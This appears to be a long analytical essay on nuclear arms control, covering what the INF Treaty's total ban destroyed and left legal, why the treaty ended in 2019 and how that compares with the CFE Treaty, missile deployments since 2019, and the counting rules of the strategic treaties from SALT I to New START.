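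The strategic arms treaties also concentrated on missiles and launchers because, according to the Foreign Service Journal, satellites can easily see them and count them as they are destroyed, whereas a warhead removed from its missile goes into storage. The INF negotiators very probably reasoned the same way. A warhead is small enough to hide almost anywhere, and neither side knew how many the other had built, so watching the destruction of 1,000 would not have shown how many remained. An inspector would also have had to examine a warhead closely to confirm it was real, and could have learned how it worked. The US Department of Energy had already objected to much less intrusive visits.

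The ban therefore eliminated a means of delivering nuclear weapons but probably made little immediate difference to how many nuclear devices existed. A device without a missile is much less dangerous than one on a mobile launcher in West Germany. But the retained devices could be reused in permitted weapons, and a count of destroyed missiles would not show whether they were.

### How much a ceiling would have destroyed

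Some of the ceilings that negotiators discussed would not have required the United States to destroy any missiles. In 1982 Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed an informal compromise, later known as the "walk in the woods", that would have allowed each side 75 INF launchers in Europe. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) calculate in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that the United States could have had 300 cruise missile warheads there and the Soviet Union 225 warheads on SS-20s. The United States had not yet deployed any, so it would have been building up to the limit. Both governments rejected the idea. The American proposal of autumn 1983, which would have let each side deploy 420 warheads worldwide, would also have allowed an American buildup.

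A state that exceeds a limit on deployed missiles can comply by moving the surplus into storage. If the limit applies only to one region, the state can move the missiles elsewhere. The American draft of March 1987 closed most of these gaps by setting a worldwide ceiling and requiring each side to destroy or convert its surplus.

If that ceiling had covered stored missiles as well as deployed ones, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s and the United States 100 missiles, a total of 133 of the 1,566 longer-range missiles they eventually destroyed. Going from 100 warheads to zero therefore added less than a tenth to the number of these missiles destroyed, though under the ceiling some others might have been converted instead of destroyed.

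The shorter-range missiles made a larger difference. The March draft set equal limits on them instead of banning them. An American proposal from February 1986 would have set the limit at or below the Soviet level of January 1982. The United States had none deployed, so a high limit would have let the Soviet Union keep most of its force and let the Americans build one to match. Double global zero eliminated all 1,126 of the two countries' shorter-range missiles, about 42% of all the missiles destroyed under the treaty. It isn't clear how many of them a negotiated ceiling would have spared.

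Even the falling cap of the treaty's first three years needed five rules for longer-range missiles. After 29 months, each side could deploy launchers for no more than 171 warheads and missiles carrying no more than 180. Including those in storage, its launchers and missiles were each limited to 200 warheads' worth. The fifth rule stopped a party from raising the proportion of ballistic missiles in its remaining force. Without it, the Americans could have destroyed their slow cruise missiles first and kept the Pershing IIs, which worried Moscow more. Seven months later the limit fell to zero, which made these rules unnecessary.

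### What the ban left legal

The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes. It did not cover missiles launched from the sea or air, ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km or above 5,500 km, or the nuclear bombs that NATO aircraft carried.

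In some cases the permitted weapon closely resembled the banned one. Bohlen and colleagues trace the American ground-launched cruise missile to 1979, when West Germany did not want to be the only country hosting new missiles and the Pershing II would have reached less Soviet territory from anywhere else. Washington had nothing else in development, so it put the Tomahawk, a cruise missile designed for ships and submarines, on a truck. The treaty eliminated the truck-mounted version but allowed the naval one. *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces' Balance*, a critical article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that the Soviet Union could stockpile banned cruise missiles by passing them off as naval ones.

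Other countries' missiles were outside the treaty too. West Germany had 72 Pershing IAs, whose nuclear warheads the United States held. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August 1987 to dismantle them if the two superpowers scrapped theirs, and the last went out of service in October 1990. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s. East Germany's were gone by November 1991, but Slovakia kept some until 2000 and Bulgaria until 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union had destroyed its own.

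The 500 km boundary also had odd effects on which missiles survived. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, Soviet critics maintained that the SS-23 had never flown 500 km in a test and that Moscow had included it only because the Americans insisted. Meanwhile, NATO was planning a new missile with a range just under 500 km.

### NATO's plans to compensate

NATO officials were discussing replacements before the treaty was finished. In September 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported three main options: more sea-launched cruise missiles, a new air-launched cruise missile, and a modernised version of the Lance, a ground-launched missile with a range of 75 miles (about 120 km). NATO's strategy of "flexible response" relied on being able to threaten a Soviet invader with nuclear weapons of increasing power and range. Some strategists thought the ban would remove a step between the short-range weapons in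 Europe and the strategic missiles in the United States.

Governments described these plans cautiously. George Younger, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that NATO defence ministers, meeting in Monterey in November 1987, had welcomed the coming treaty and promised whatever measures might be needed to keep their remaining nuclear forces effective (Hansard, 1987). Opposition MPs suspected that the ministers meant to bring the capability back in another form. On the day of the signing, they asked the government what "compensatory measures" and what "buttressing" in nuclear weaponry it was considering (Hansard, 1987).

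The Follow-on to Lance was the plan that went furthest. In *NATO and INF Modernization Issues*, a since-released memo to Reagan's national security adviser Colin Powell, Mahley (2023) reported that the West German defence ministry was willing, even eager, to go ahead with it. The ministry wanted a range of around 450 km, nearly four times that of the existing Lance. Such a missile would have recovered some of the reach of the banned shorter-range missiles without breaking the treaty.

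This is a less clear case of displacement than it looks, because the programme began before the INF Treaty. Larsen (1991), in *The Politics of NATO Short-Range Nuclear Modernization 1983-1990*, traces it to a NATO decision of 1983, when the alliance was still deploying the missiles it later gave up. Ministers agreed that year to cut the American nuclear weapons in Europe by 2,400, to about 4,500, and to improve the rest. NATO would probably have wanted a successor to the Lance even without the treaty. The ban seems to have strengthened the argument for the new missile and perhaps added a reason to want a longer range.

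The West German government was divided. Kohl wanted negotiations to reduce short-range missiles, which, if fired from West Germany, could hit only East or West German soil. Britain and the United States wanted to wait. According to Larsen, the dispute nearly ruined NATO's fortieth anniversary summit in May 1989. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the missile on 3 May 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. Larsen thinks their fall made the decision easier, but that German and American domestic politics were already pushing towards it.

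The other two options did not last much longer. The air-launched missile was still in development when Larsen finished his study in 1991. That autumn, the United States and the Soviet Union began large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. Richter reports that the United States withdrew and destroyed all its ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km, along with its nuclear artillery shells. The American nuclear force in Europe, which had once numbered 7,400 weapons, fell to between 400 and 600, all of them aircraft bombs. Both countries also pledged to remove nuclear cruise missiles from their ships and submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Cruise Missiles* (2015).

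Most of the weapons NATO planned as compensation were never deployed or were later withdrawn. The ban deserves little of the credit, because the Soviet threat that had justified the new weapons was disappearing, and a ceiling on INF missiles might have had the same result. The treaty may have helped by making close substitutes embarrassing. Officials had warned in 1987 that new deployments could look like a way around it and set off protests like those of 1983. But we cannot know how NATO would have behaved if the Cold War had continued for another ten years.

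### Strategic missiles and the old targets

The most visible Soviet replacement was the SS-25, the intercontinental missile whose resemblance to the SS-20 had caused so much trouble for inspectors. The treaty let a party convert an INF base for a permitted ground-launched missile if it gave 30 days' notice, and the Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases for SS-25s. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so a base that exchanged them one for one lost two-thirds of its warheads.

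The Soviet Union was already producing the SS-25 and converting SS-20 bases to hold it before the ban. The ban may have made more bases available sooner. Whether the SS-25s at these bases took over the SS-20's targets in Western Europe was secret.

American officials worried in 1987 that both sides would expand their strategic forces to cover the targets that INF missiles had covered. Neither side did so on a large scale. START I, which took effect in 1994, cut deployed strategic warheads from about 12,000 to 6,000 on each side. More likely, the two sides assigned those targets to strategic weapons they already had, a change that satellites could not detect.

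Strategic missiles had covered many of these targets all along. Bohlen and colleagues point out that before 1979 Washington did not find the SS-20 especially threatening, partly because NATO's commander already had some American strategic weapons in his war plans. They call the strategic arsenals a kind of insurance that made both governments freer to give up their INF missiles. The Soviet leadership could accept having none because it believed a force able to deter the United States could also deter Britain, France and China.

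The INF Treaty is harder to treat as a model for other bans because the parties had substitutes for the missiles they destroyed. Parties to a ban on a weapon with no substitute would give up much more, although the destruction would also matter more.

Conventional weapons took over some of the missiles' role. In *After the INF* (April 1989), General William Kirk of the US Air Force argued that the defence of Europe would now depend more on existing forces and conventional arms. He wanted faster progress on new air-to-air missiles and on equipment that lets aircraft attack at night. These programmes, too, were already under way, and the ban gave their supporters another argument.

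The longest-lasting shift may be to cruise missiles launched from the air and sea. Russia Matters observes that these missiles have spread and can now deliver nuclear warheads across much of the European territory the treaty was meant to protect. This change took decades and owed much to better guidance and demand for conventional strikes, so the ban is at most a partial cause.

### What the substitutes could not do

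The treaty changed little about which targets each side could destroy, but the banned missiles differed from their substitutes in how quickly they reached those targets and where they were based.

The Pershing II could reach its targets within minutes. The Americans put its range at 1,800 km, enough to reach the western edge of Moscow from West Germany. The Soviets put it at 2,400 km, which would have brought the whole city within reach. Soviet officials seem to have been especially concerned about this missile. In 1986 they indicated that they might accept 100 American warheads in Europe if all of them were on cruise missiles, which could carry the same kind of warhead but flew much more slowly. Eliminating the Pershing II probably helped crisis stability, though submarines near the Soviet coast could still have struck quickly.

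The other difference was where the missiles were based. By 1987 the United States had operating bases for INF missiles in five allied countries, and the Soviet Union had seven bases for shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. All of them closed. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, explains that many Europeans had wanted American missiles on their soil because they feared that a president might not risk an attack on American cities to defend Europe. Missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory were meant to tie American security to Europe's, so that Moscow could not expect to keep a nuclear war confined to Europe. A Tomahawk on a submarine could hit the same airfield, but the submarine could sail away, and no allied government had to accept the political risk of hosting the missile.

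The bombs that stayed in Europe preserved part of this tie. Gottemoeller put their number at about 480 in 2007 and thought allies valued them mainly as a political link. Some Western officials believed the Soviet SS-20 had frightened Europeans chiefly because Moscow deployed it so openly. Strategic missiles deep inside the Soviet Union had threatened the same cities for years without causing comparable alarm.

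Some Russian officials later regretted the exchange. In February 2007 Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, told the Russian parliament that the loss of the SS-20 had left the country much weaker. Russia still had strategic missiles that could reach the SS-20's old targets, and Ivanov had a reason to exaggerate because the United States was then renewing its plans for missile defences in Europe.

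## The INF Treaty: why the ban ended in 2019

The INF Treaty had no expiry date and lasted 31 years. It ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile. Russian leaders had been unhappy with the treaty for more than a decade. Sergei Ivanov talked to American officials about leaving as early as 2005, according to *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019), and in February 2007 he told parliament how much the loss of the SS-20 had cost. Any arms treaty can fail once a party stops wanting it, but a ban may fail sooner than a ceiling if the parties come to want a few of the weapons and have no lawful way to get them.

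The missile in dispute was the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The Congressional Research Service summarises the American case, which Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018. Russia began developing the missile covertly, probably by the mid-2000s, and finished its flight tests by 2015. It first tested the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher on land. Each kind of test could appear legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia at first would not acknowledge the missile, then said that it had flown less than 480 km. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice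 of withdrawal.

### The argument that a limit would have lasted

Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz, then doctoral candidates in political science, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that future treaties should use limits rather than bans. They accept that a ban is much easier to verify, but they think better satellites have made breaches of a limit easier to detect. Their main argument is that a permanent ban gives governments little room to adjust when circumstances change, and by 2018 both parties had reasons to want at least a few intermediate-range missiles.

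Russia's reason was NATO's eastward expansion. Short-range missiles fired from the Russian mainland would have difficulty reaching important targets in western Europe or the American missile defence sites in eastern Europe. This mattered less in 1987, when Moscow controlled territory much further west. Its most forward base is now Kaliningrad, an enclave surrounded by NATO members. Russia and the United States also had to think about states outside the treaty, above all China. About 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined. Blair and Schwartz suggest the treaty might have had a better chance if it had allowed the two countries to build some of the banned missiles "within reasonable limits".

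The effect of a cap would have depended on the number of missiles allowed and where they could go. The two governments came closest to adopting a cap with the Reykjavik formula of 100 warheads each and none in Europe. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) cites a newspaper report that, by 2019, the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729. If each battalion had no more than 25 single-warhead missiles, the whole force would have fitted under the Reykjavik ceiling. But Russia would have had to keep it in Asia, where it would have been of little use against NATO. The United States would have had to keep its 100 warheads at home, where nearly all of them would have been out of range of China.

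A ceiling that satisfied both the United States and Russia in 2018 would have had to allow more missiles or set looser rules on where they were based, and probably both. Those terms might have helped the treaty survive, but they would have made it less worth signing in 1987 because they would have left in place much of the Soviet SS-20 force, which NATO most wanted to remove.

The ban was also less restrictive than the word "zero" implies, because it did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage". But ground-launched missiles still had some advantages. Anderson and Nelson point out that Russia could fire the 9M729 from deep inside its own territory, behind its air defences. They also expected American ships and aircraft to face growing risks in a future war,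 which would make launchers on land more useful to the United States.

### Which other explanations depend on zero

Blair and Schwartz also blame the treaty's scope, its membership, its temporary inspections and its lack of a revision procedure. A cap on numbers could have had all of these faults, but the ban made some of them worse.

Blair and Schwartz think Russia might have given up nuclear missiles of this kind if the treaty had let it keep conventional ones, and they note that many Americans who favoured withdrawal did not want new nuclear missiles in Asia either. Their argument is about which weapons the treaty should cover. A ceiling on nuclear and conventional missiles together would have raised the same objection, while a ban on nuclear ones alone would have avoided it. But a nuclear-only ban would have been much harder to verify. The 9M729 can carry either kind of warhead, so inspectors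 would have had to find out what was inside each missile, and the treaty's negotiators had avoided warhead inspections altogether.

A cap that bound only Moscow and Washington would have left China as free to build these missiles as the ban did. The ban did make the contrast starker, because it allowed the two parties none of a weapon that their neighbours and rivals were building.

The treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The inspections ended in 2001. Blair and Schwartz argue that evidence from inspectors would have made Russia's breach more embarrassing and harder to deny. Anderson and Nelson explain that the treaty's design rested on the assumption that there would be enough confidence once both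 arsenals were gone. A ban doesn't require inspections to stop, but having no missiles left probably made stopping seem reasonable, whereas under a ceiling inspectors would still have had missiles to count in 2002.

Continuing the same inspections might not have been enough. Inspectors visited sites listed under the treaty, and Russia could have built and based a new missile elsewhere. The United States discovered the 9M729 without these inspections.

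The treaty had a Special Verification Commission to settle disputes, but it met only when a party asked, and it did not meet between October 2003 and November 2016. The treaty had no regular review conferences and no process for considering new technology. Blair and Schwartz propose a "Changing Circumstances Clause" for future treaties, under which any party could demand renegotiation and the treaty would lapse if the talks failed.

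A ceiling is easier to revise than a ban because negotiators can raise it slightly, whereas changing a ban to allow even ten missiles would bring back all the activity needed to support a missile force. Negotiators could have exempted a region or a type of warhead, but that would have been a different treaty. One of the options Thielmann (2017) listed for reviving the treaty in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?* was to turn the ban on ground-launched cruise missiles into a limit on all nuclear-armed missiles of INF range, by counting their warheads as strategic. This would have preserved some restraint but ended the complete ban on ground-launched cruise missiles.

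### A treaty designed for the 1980s

Anderson and Nelson similarly call the treaty "wildly successful in its time yet wholly inflexible", but most of their evidence is about how much changed around it. In the late 1980s, analysts counted only eight states that could build missiles with ranges above 300 km, even with some foreign help. By 2017, six states had deployed ballistic missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, and six had deployed ones with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 km. China alone had six types in the shorter range and four in the longer.

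Russia tried to change the treaty openly. At a security conference in Munich in February 2007, President Vladimir Putin listed countries that had the kind of missiles it banned, including Iran, Pakistan and both Koreas, and complained that only Russia and the United States were barred from having them. Russia asked the United States to end the treaty jointly. The United States declined, but in October the two governments appealed at the United Nations for other countries to join. China and the other countries with these missiles were not interested.

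Coats's dates cast doubt on Anderson and Nelson's account that the Kremlin decided to cheat after this appeal failed. If covert work on the 9M729 had begun by the mid-2000s, Russia was already developing the missile when it invited other countries to give up theirs. Russia may have hoped for a wider ban while preparing for the appeal to fail, or it may have already decided to cheat. Either way, the appeal is weaker evidence than it first appears that the treaty's rigidity drove Russia to cheat.

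The European fears that had led the United States to deploy missiles on the continent had also faded. When the United States told its allies about the 9M729 in 2014, they treated it mainly as a compliance problem and did not ask for new missiles in response. A cap on missile numbers would have become outdated too, because negotiators would have set it to suit the alliance politics of 1987.

Anderson and Nelson only partly blame the treaty's design. Russia broke other agreements too, and its leaders associated the arms treaties of that period with national weakness. Anderson and Nelson think this would probably have endangered the INF Treaty whatever its merits.

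### A ceiling that failed sooner

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a good test of the case for limits, because it had most of the features that Blair and Schwartz recommend. NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed it in November 1990. It allowed each alliance to keep up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Lower limits applied in certain zones, including the northern and southern flanks.

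| | INF Treaty | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Zero | Ceilings on five kinds of weapon |
| Members | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | 22 states at first, later 30 |
| In force from | 1988 | 1992 |
| Intended duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| On-site inspections | Ended after 13 years | No end date |
| Revision | No regular reviews | Regular review conferences |
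| How Russia stopped complying | Covertly, while denying it | Openly, by suspending the treaty in 2007 |
| Formal end | US withdrawal in 2019 | Russian withdrawal in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it |

The ceilings proved easier to adjust. In the mid-1990s Russia was fighting in Chechnya and wanted more armour in the North Caucasus than the flank limits allowed. In 1996 the members agreed to redraw the flank zone so that Russia could keep more there. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the totals for each alliance with national ceilings, since the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and NATO was growing. It is hard to imagine amending the INF Treaty in a comparable way.

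But the adapted treaty never came into force. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia did not withdraw them all. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, 15 years after that treaty took effect. Russia objected to the flank limits, to NATO's expansion and to the failure to ratify the new version. The overall ceilings can't have been the main reason, because Russia's total forces in the treaty area were below them at the time.

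The CFE Treaty's failure counts against the claim that a ceiling would have saved the INF Treaty. The CFE Treaty had spare room under its limits, many members, permanent inspections and a working revision process, and Russia still abandoned it. Blair and Schwartz could reply that it covered conventional weapons, which they advise future negotiators to leave out. Both treaties also involved the same Russian government in the same years, so they may have failed mostly because of its quarrel with NATO.

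Treaties that capped weapons have ended too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on missile defences ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, and New START expired in February 2026. Bans have also lost members when threats grew, as when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine ban. The choice between a ban and a cap may still matter, but permitting a few missiles would not have been enough to keep Russia and the United States in the INF Treaty permanently.

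Russia also handled the two treaties differently, suspending the CFE Treaty publicly but staying in the INF Treaty while secretly breaking it. In December 2018 Putin still said he did not want the INF Treaty destroyed. He had a reason to mean it, since the ban kept American ground-launched missiles out of Europe even while Russia was violating it.

### A clear rule and a missile that was hard to classify

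The opposite view is that the ban worked because it left no doubt about what counted as a violation. Once the United States had identified the 9M729 as a ground-launched missile of INF range, every missile and launcher of that type was illegal, however many Russia had. By February 2019 all the NATO allies had condemned the breach, though Germany had wanted more time for diplomacy.

It was hard to prove whether the 9M729 was a banned missile. Banned and permitted missiles were even harder to tell apart than they had been in the case of the SS-20. A cruise missile's range depends partly on how much fuel it carries, and the permitted sea- and air-launched versions were nearly identical to the banned ground-launched ones. Thielmann counts the decision to ban only the ground-launched versions among the treaty's built-in weaknesses. In January 2019 Russian officials showed foreign military attachés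 the 9M729's canister. They said the missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that it flew no further. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the US government objected that displaying a canister could not prove how far the missile flies.

The United States had the test data but was reluctant to reveal how it got them. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but gave the public much less. Blair and Schwartz think this vagueness made Russia's denials more credible, and note that people had questioned whether the Americans were mistaking a legal sea-launched missile for a banned one.

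Russia similarly argued that the Mk-41 launcher at the American missile defence site in Romania was banned, because the Mk-41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones and with the target missiles used in missile defence tests. Anderson and Nelson dismissed these charges as spurious. Thielmann took the launcher complaint more seriously and suggested letting Russian inspectors examine the sites in exchange for visits to Russian ones.

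The ban probably made this dispute harder to settle than a ceiling would have. Under a ceiling, the parties would still have had to decide whether the 9M729 counted towards the limit. But the stakes might have been lower, because Russia could have ended the argument by counting the missile as one of its permitted ones, without admitting a violation. The ban did not allow that compromise. At the two sides' last meeting before the notice of withdrawal, in January 2019, the Americans said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and everything that supported it, while Russia offered only a demonstration.

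The clear rule also did little to speed up the American response. American officials saw activity that worried them as early as 2008, according to press reports, but did not confront Russia until 2013 or call a meeting of the commission until 2016. Anderson and Nelson think the delay may have led Moscow to conclude that Washington was unsure how much it valued the treaty.

### Ground-launched missiles since 2019

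After the treaty ended, Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy INF missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected it because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 he also offered mutual inspections, with NATO checking Kaliningrad for the 9M729 and Russia checking the missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on INF missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

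The US Army has since deployed the Typhon, a ground-based launcher for Tomahawks that uses a version of the Mk-41. It took the Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024, and took both the Typhon and its new long-range hypersonic missile to Australia in July 2025. The Typhon makes Russia's worry that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks more plausible, though it doesn't prove that they could have. These American missiles carry conventional warheads, which fits Blair and Schwartz's view that the ban on conventional missiles was what the United States most wanted to escape.

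The American Precision Strike Missile was also designed to stay just under the treaty's 500 km threshold, with an original maximum range of 499 km. In October 2021, the United States tested it beyond that range. The Russian foreign ministry later pointed out that such a test would have made every launcher of that type illegal under the treaty.

Russia's main new weapon is the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that it first fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at about 3,500 km with several warheads. He and his colleagues believe it combines the first two stages of a Yars-type intercontinental missile with a new front section. If so, Russia didn't have to start from nothing. The ban on testing had stopped it from flying INF missiles, but it kept making and flying larger ones that the treaty permitted.

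On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and called Western deployments a direct threat to Russian security (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*). The practical change was small, because Russia had deployed the 9M729 throughout and was already producing the Oreshnik. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of a brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus (Murdoch, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, 2026). The Belarusian foreign minister called the deployment a forced response to the militarisation of the European Union (Lenta.ru, *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии*, 2026).

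American missiles have not returned to Germany. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would temporarily station a unit with Typhon launchers there, but the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in spring 2026 (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). Pentagon concern about provoking Russia may have been one reason, according to a media report summarised in ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026).

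Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in July that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks and station them on German soil. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported that the order would include Typhon launchers. The first missile may not arrive until 2031, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). Germany is also working with Britain on weapons that can fly more than 2,000 km, and both countries belong to a joint programme of six European countries for long-range missiles.

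As of late 2026, no treaty limits any of these missiles. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that European diplomats have told the Financial Times they are ready to talk to Russia about limits on deploying certain types. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A new agreement on intermediate-range missiles, whether a ban or a ceiling, would be harder to negotiate than the 1987 treaty, because it would probably have to include China and would have to deal with European countries that are now buying or developing such missiles themselves.

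## Ceilings on strategic weapons from SALT I to New START

The strategic weapons that made the INF missiles easier to give up are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers. No treaty has banned any of the three outright. Between 1972 and February 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated a series of ceilings, though at times none was legally in force. Deciding what to count was hard because each side could expand in any way the treaty didn't count.

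### A cap on launchers

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 was the offensive half of SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads.

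The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count them, but a satellite can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

That number was about to grow. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, predicted that the new Minuteman III would take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new launchers. The Air Force was putting three warheads on each of 550 missiles and leaving one on each of the other 450, for a total of 2,100.

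The Soviet Union did the same a few years later, and on a larger scale. SALT I barred it from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, so its heavy missiles stayed at roughly 300. But the heavy missile of 1972, the SS-9, usually carried one warhead, and its replacement, the SS-18, could carry ten. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, which were counted as carrying 3,080 warheads.

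| | US, 1972 | US, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,000 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 672 | 740 | 940 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,672 | 2,358 | 2,338 |
| Strategic warheads, including bombers | about 5,700 | 10,563 | about 2,500 | 10,271 |

The 1972 launcher figures are the agreement's starting levels, and the 1972 warhead figures are Pentagon estimates from the time. The 1990 figures come from data the two governments exchanged for the next treaty, START I. Over those 18 years, the number of missile launchers fell by 1 or 2% on each side, while American warheads nearly doubled and Soviet warheads quadrupled. The real increase was probably larger, because the 1990 figures count bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

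This is the simplest form of displacement, since the extra capability went into the same silos. The ceiling can't be said to have caused it, because the United States had started deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement. But the briefing notes suggest that officials connected the two. They defended the freeze on Soviet launchers as a way to protect an American "advantage in weapons", which meant warheads. A limit on silos also gives a government one more reason to put more warheads in the silos it has.

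SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, capped missile launchers and bombers together at 2,400, falling later to 2,250. It allowed no more than 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, of which at most 820 could be on land, and limited the warheads on any one missile. Satellites still couldn't show what was inside a silo, so the treaty counted launchers by type. Under an agreed statement reproduced in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, once a party had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding one.

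The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Both governments said they would respect its main limits anyway, and they broadly did until the United States exceeded them in 1986. They had also kept observing SALT I's limits after those legally expired in 1977.

### What counts as a warhead

START I (1991) was the first of these treaties to limit the total number of warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the warhead totals were calculated rather than counted directly. Each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads that the treaty's database attributed to that type.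 For most types, this was the largest number the owner had tested on the missile.

Under the rule, a missile of a ten-warhead type counted as ten even if its owner had loaded only six, so countries had little to gain by lying about how many warheads a missile carried. The drawback was that the official total could differ greatly from the number actually loaded.

Sometimes the official total was higher than the number of warheads actually deployed. In the 2000s the United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. It did not cut out their missile compartments, so each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece. This added 768 warheads to the American total, although the submarines no longer carried any nuclear warheads. A hundred empty ICBM silos also still counted because the Air Force had not blown them up or dug them out.

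The total understated the number of weapons bombers could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry 16.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had hardly any rules. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads without defining the term. The United States counted bombs stored at bomber bases, and Russia did not. Each government had to report its total only once, on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty before then.

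New START, which took effect in February 2011, counts the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Two missiles of the same type can therefore have different counts, and a country can change how many warheads a missile carries while the treaty is in force.

| | START I (1991) | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | No limit | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in all |
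| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,550 |
| Warheads counted per missile | Fixed number for each type | Each side's own definition | Actual number on that missile |
| Warheads counted per bomber | One, eight or ten | Each side's own definition | One |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | None | 18 |

START I also limited how each side could distribute its 6,000 permitted warheads. No more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* contains a further limit of 3,600 metric tons on total throw-weight, the weight that a side's missiles can send towards their targets. The United States wanted these extra limits mainly because it considered certain Soviet missiles destabilising, but New START dropped them all.

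### One bomber, one warhead

New START counts the actual warheads on missiles, but it counts each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carries. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside one would find none. The negotiators still needed some number for an aircraft that could carry many weapons, so they counted it as one warhead.

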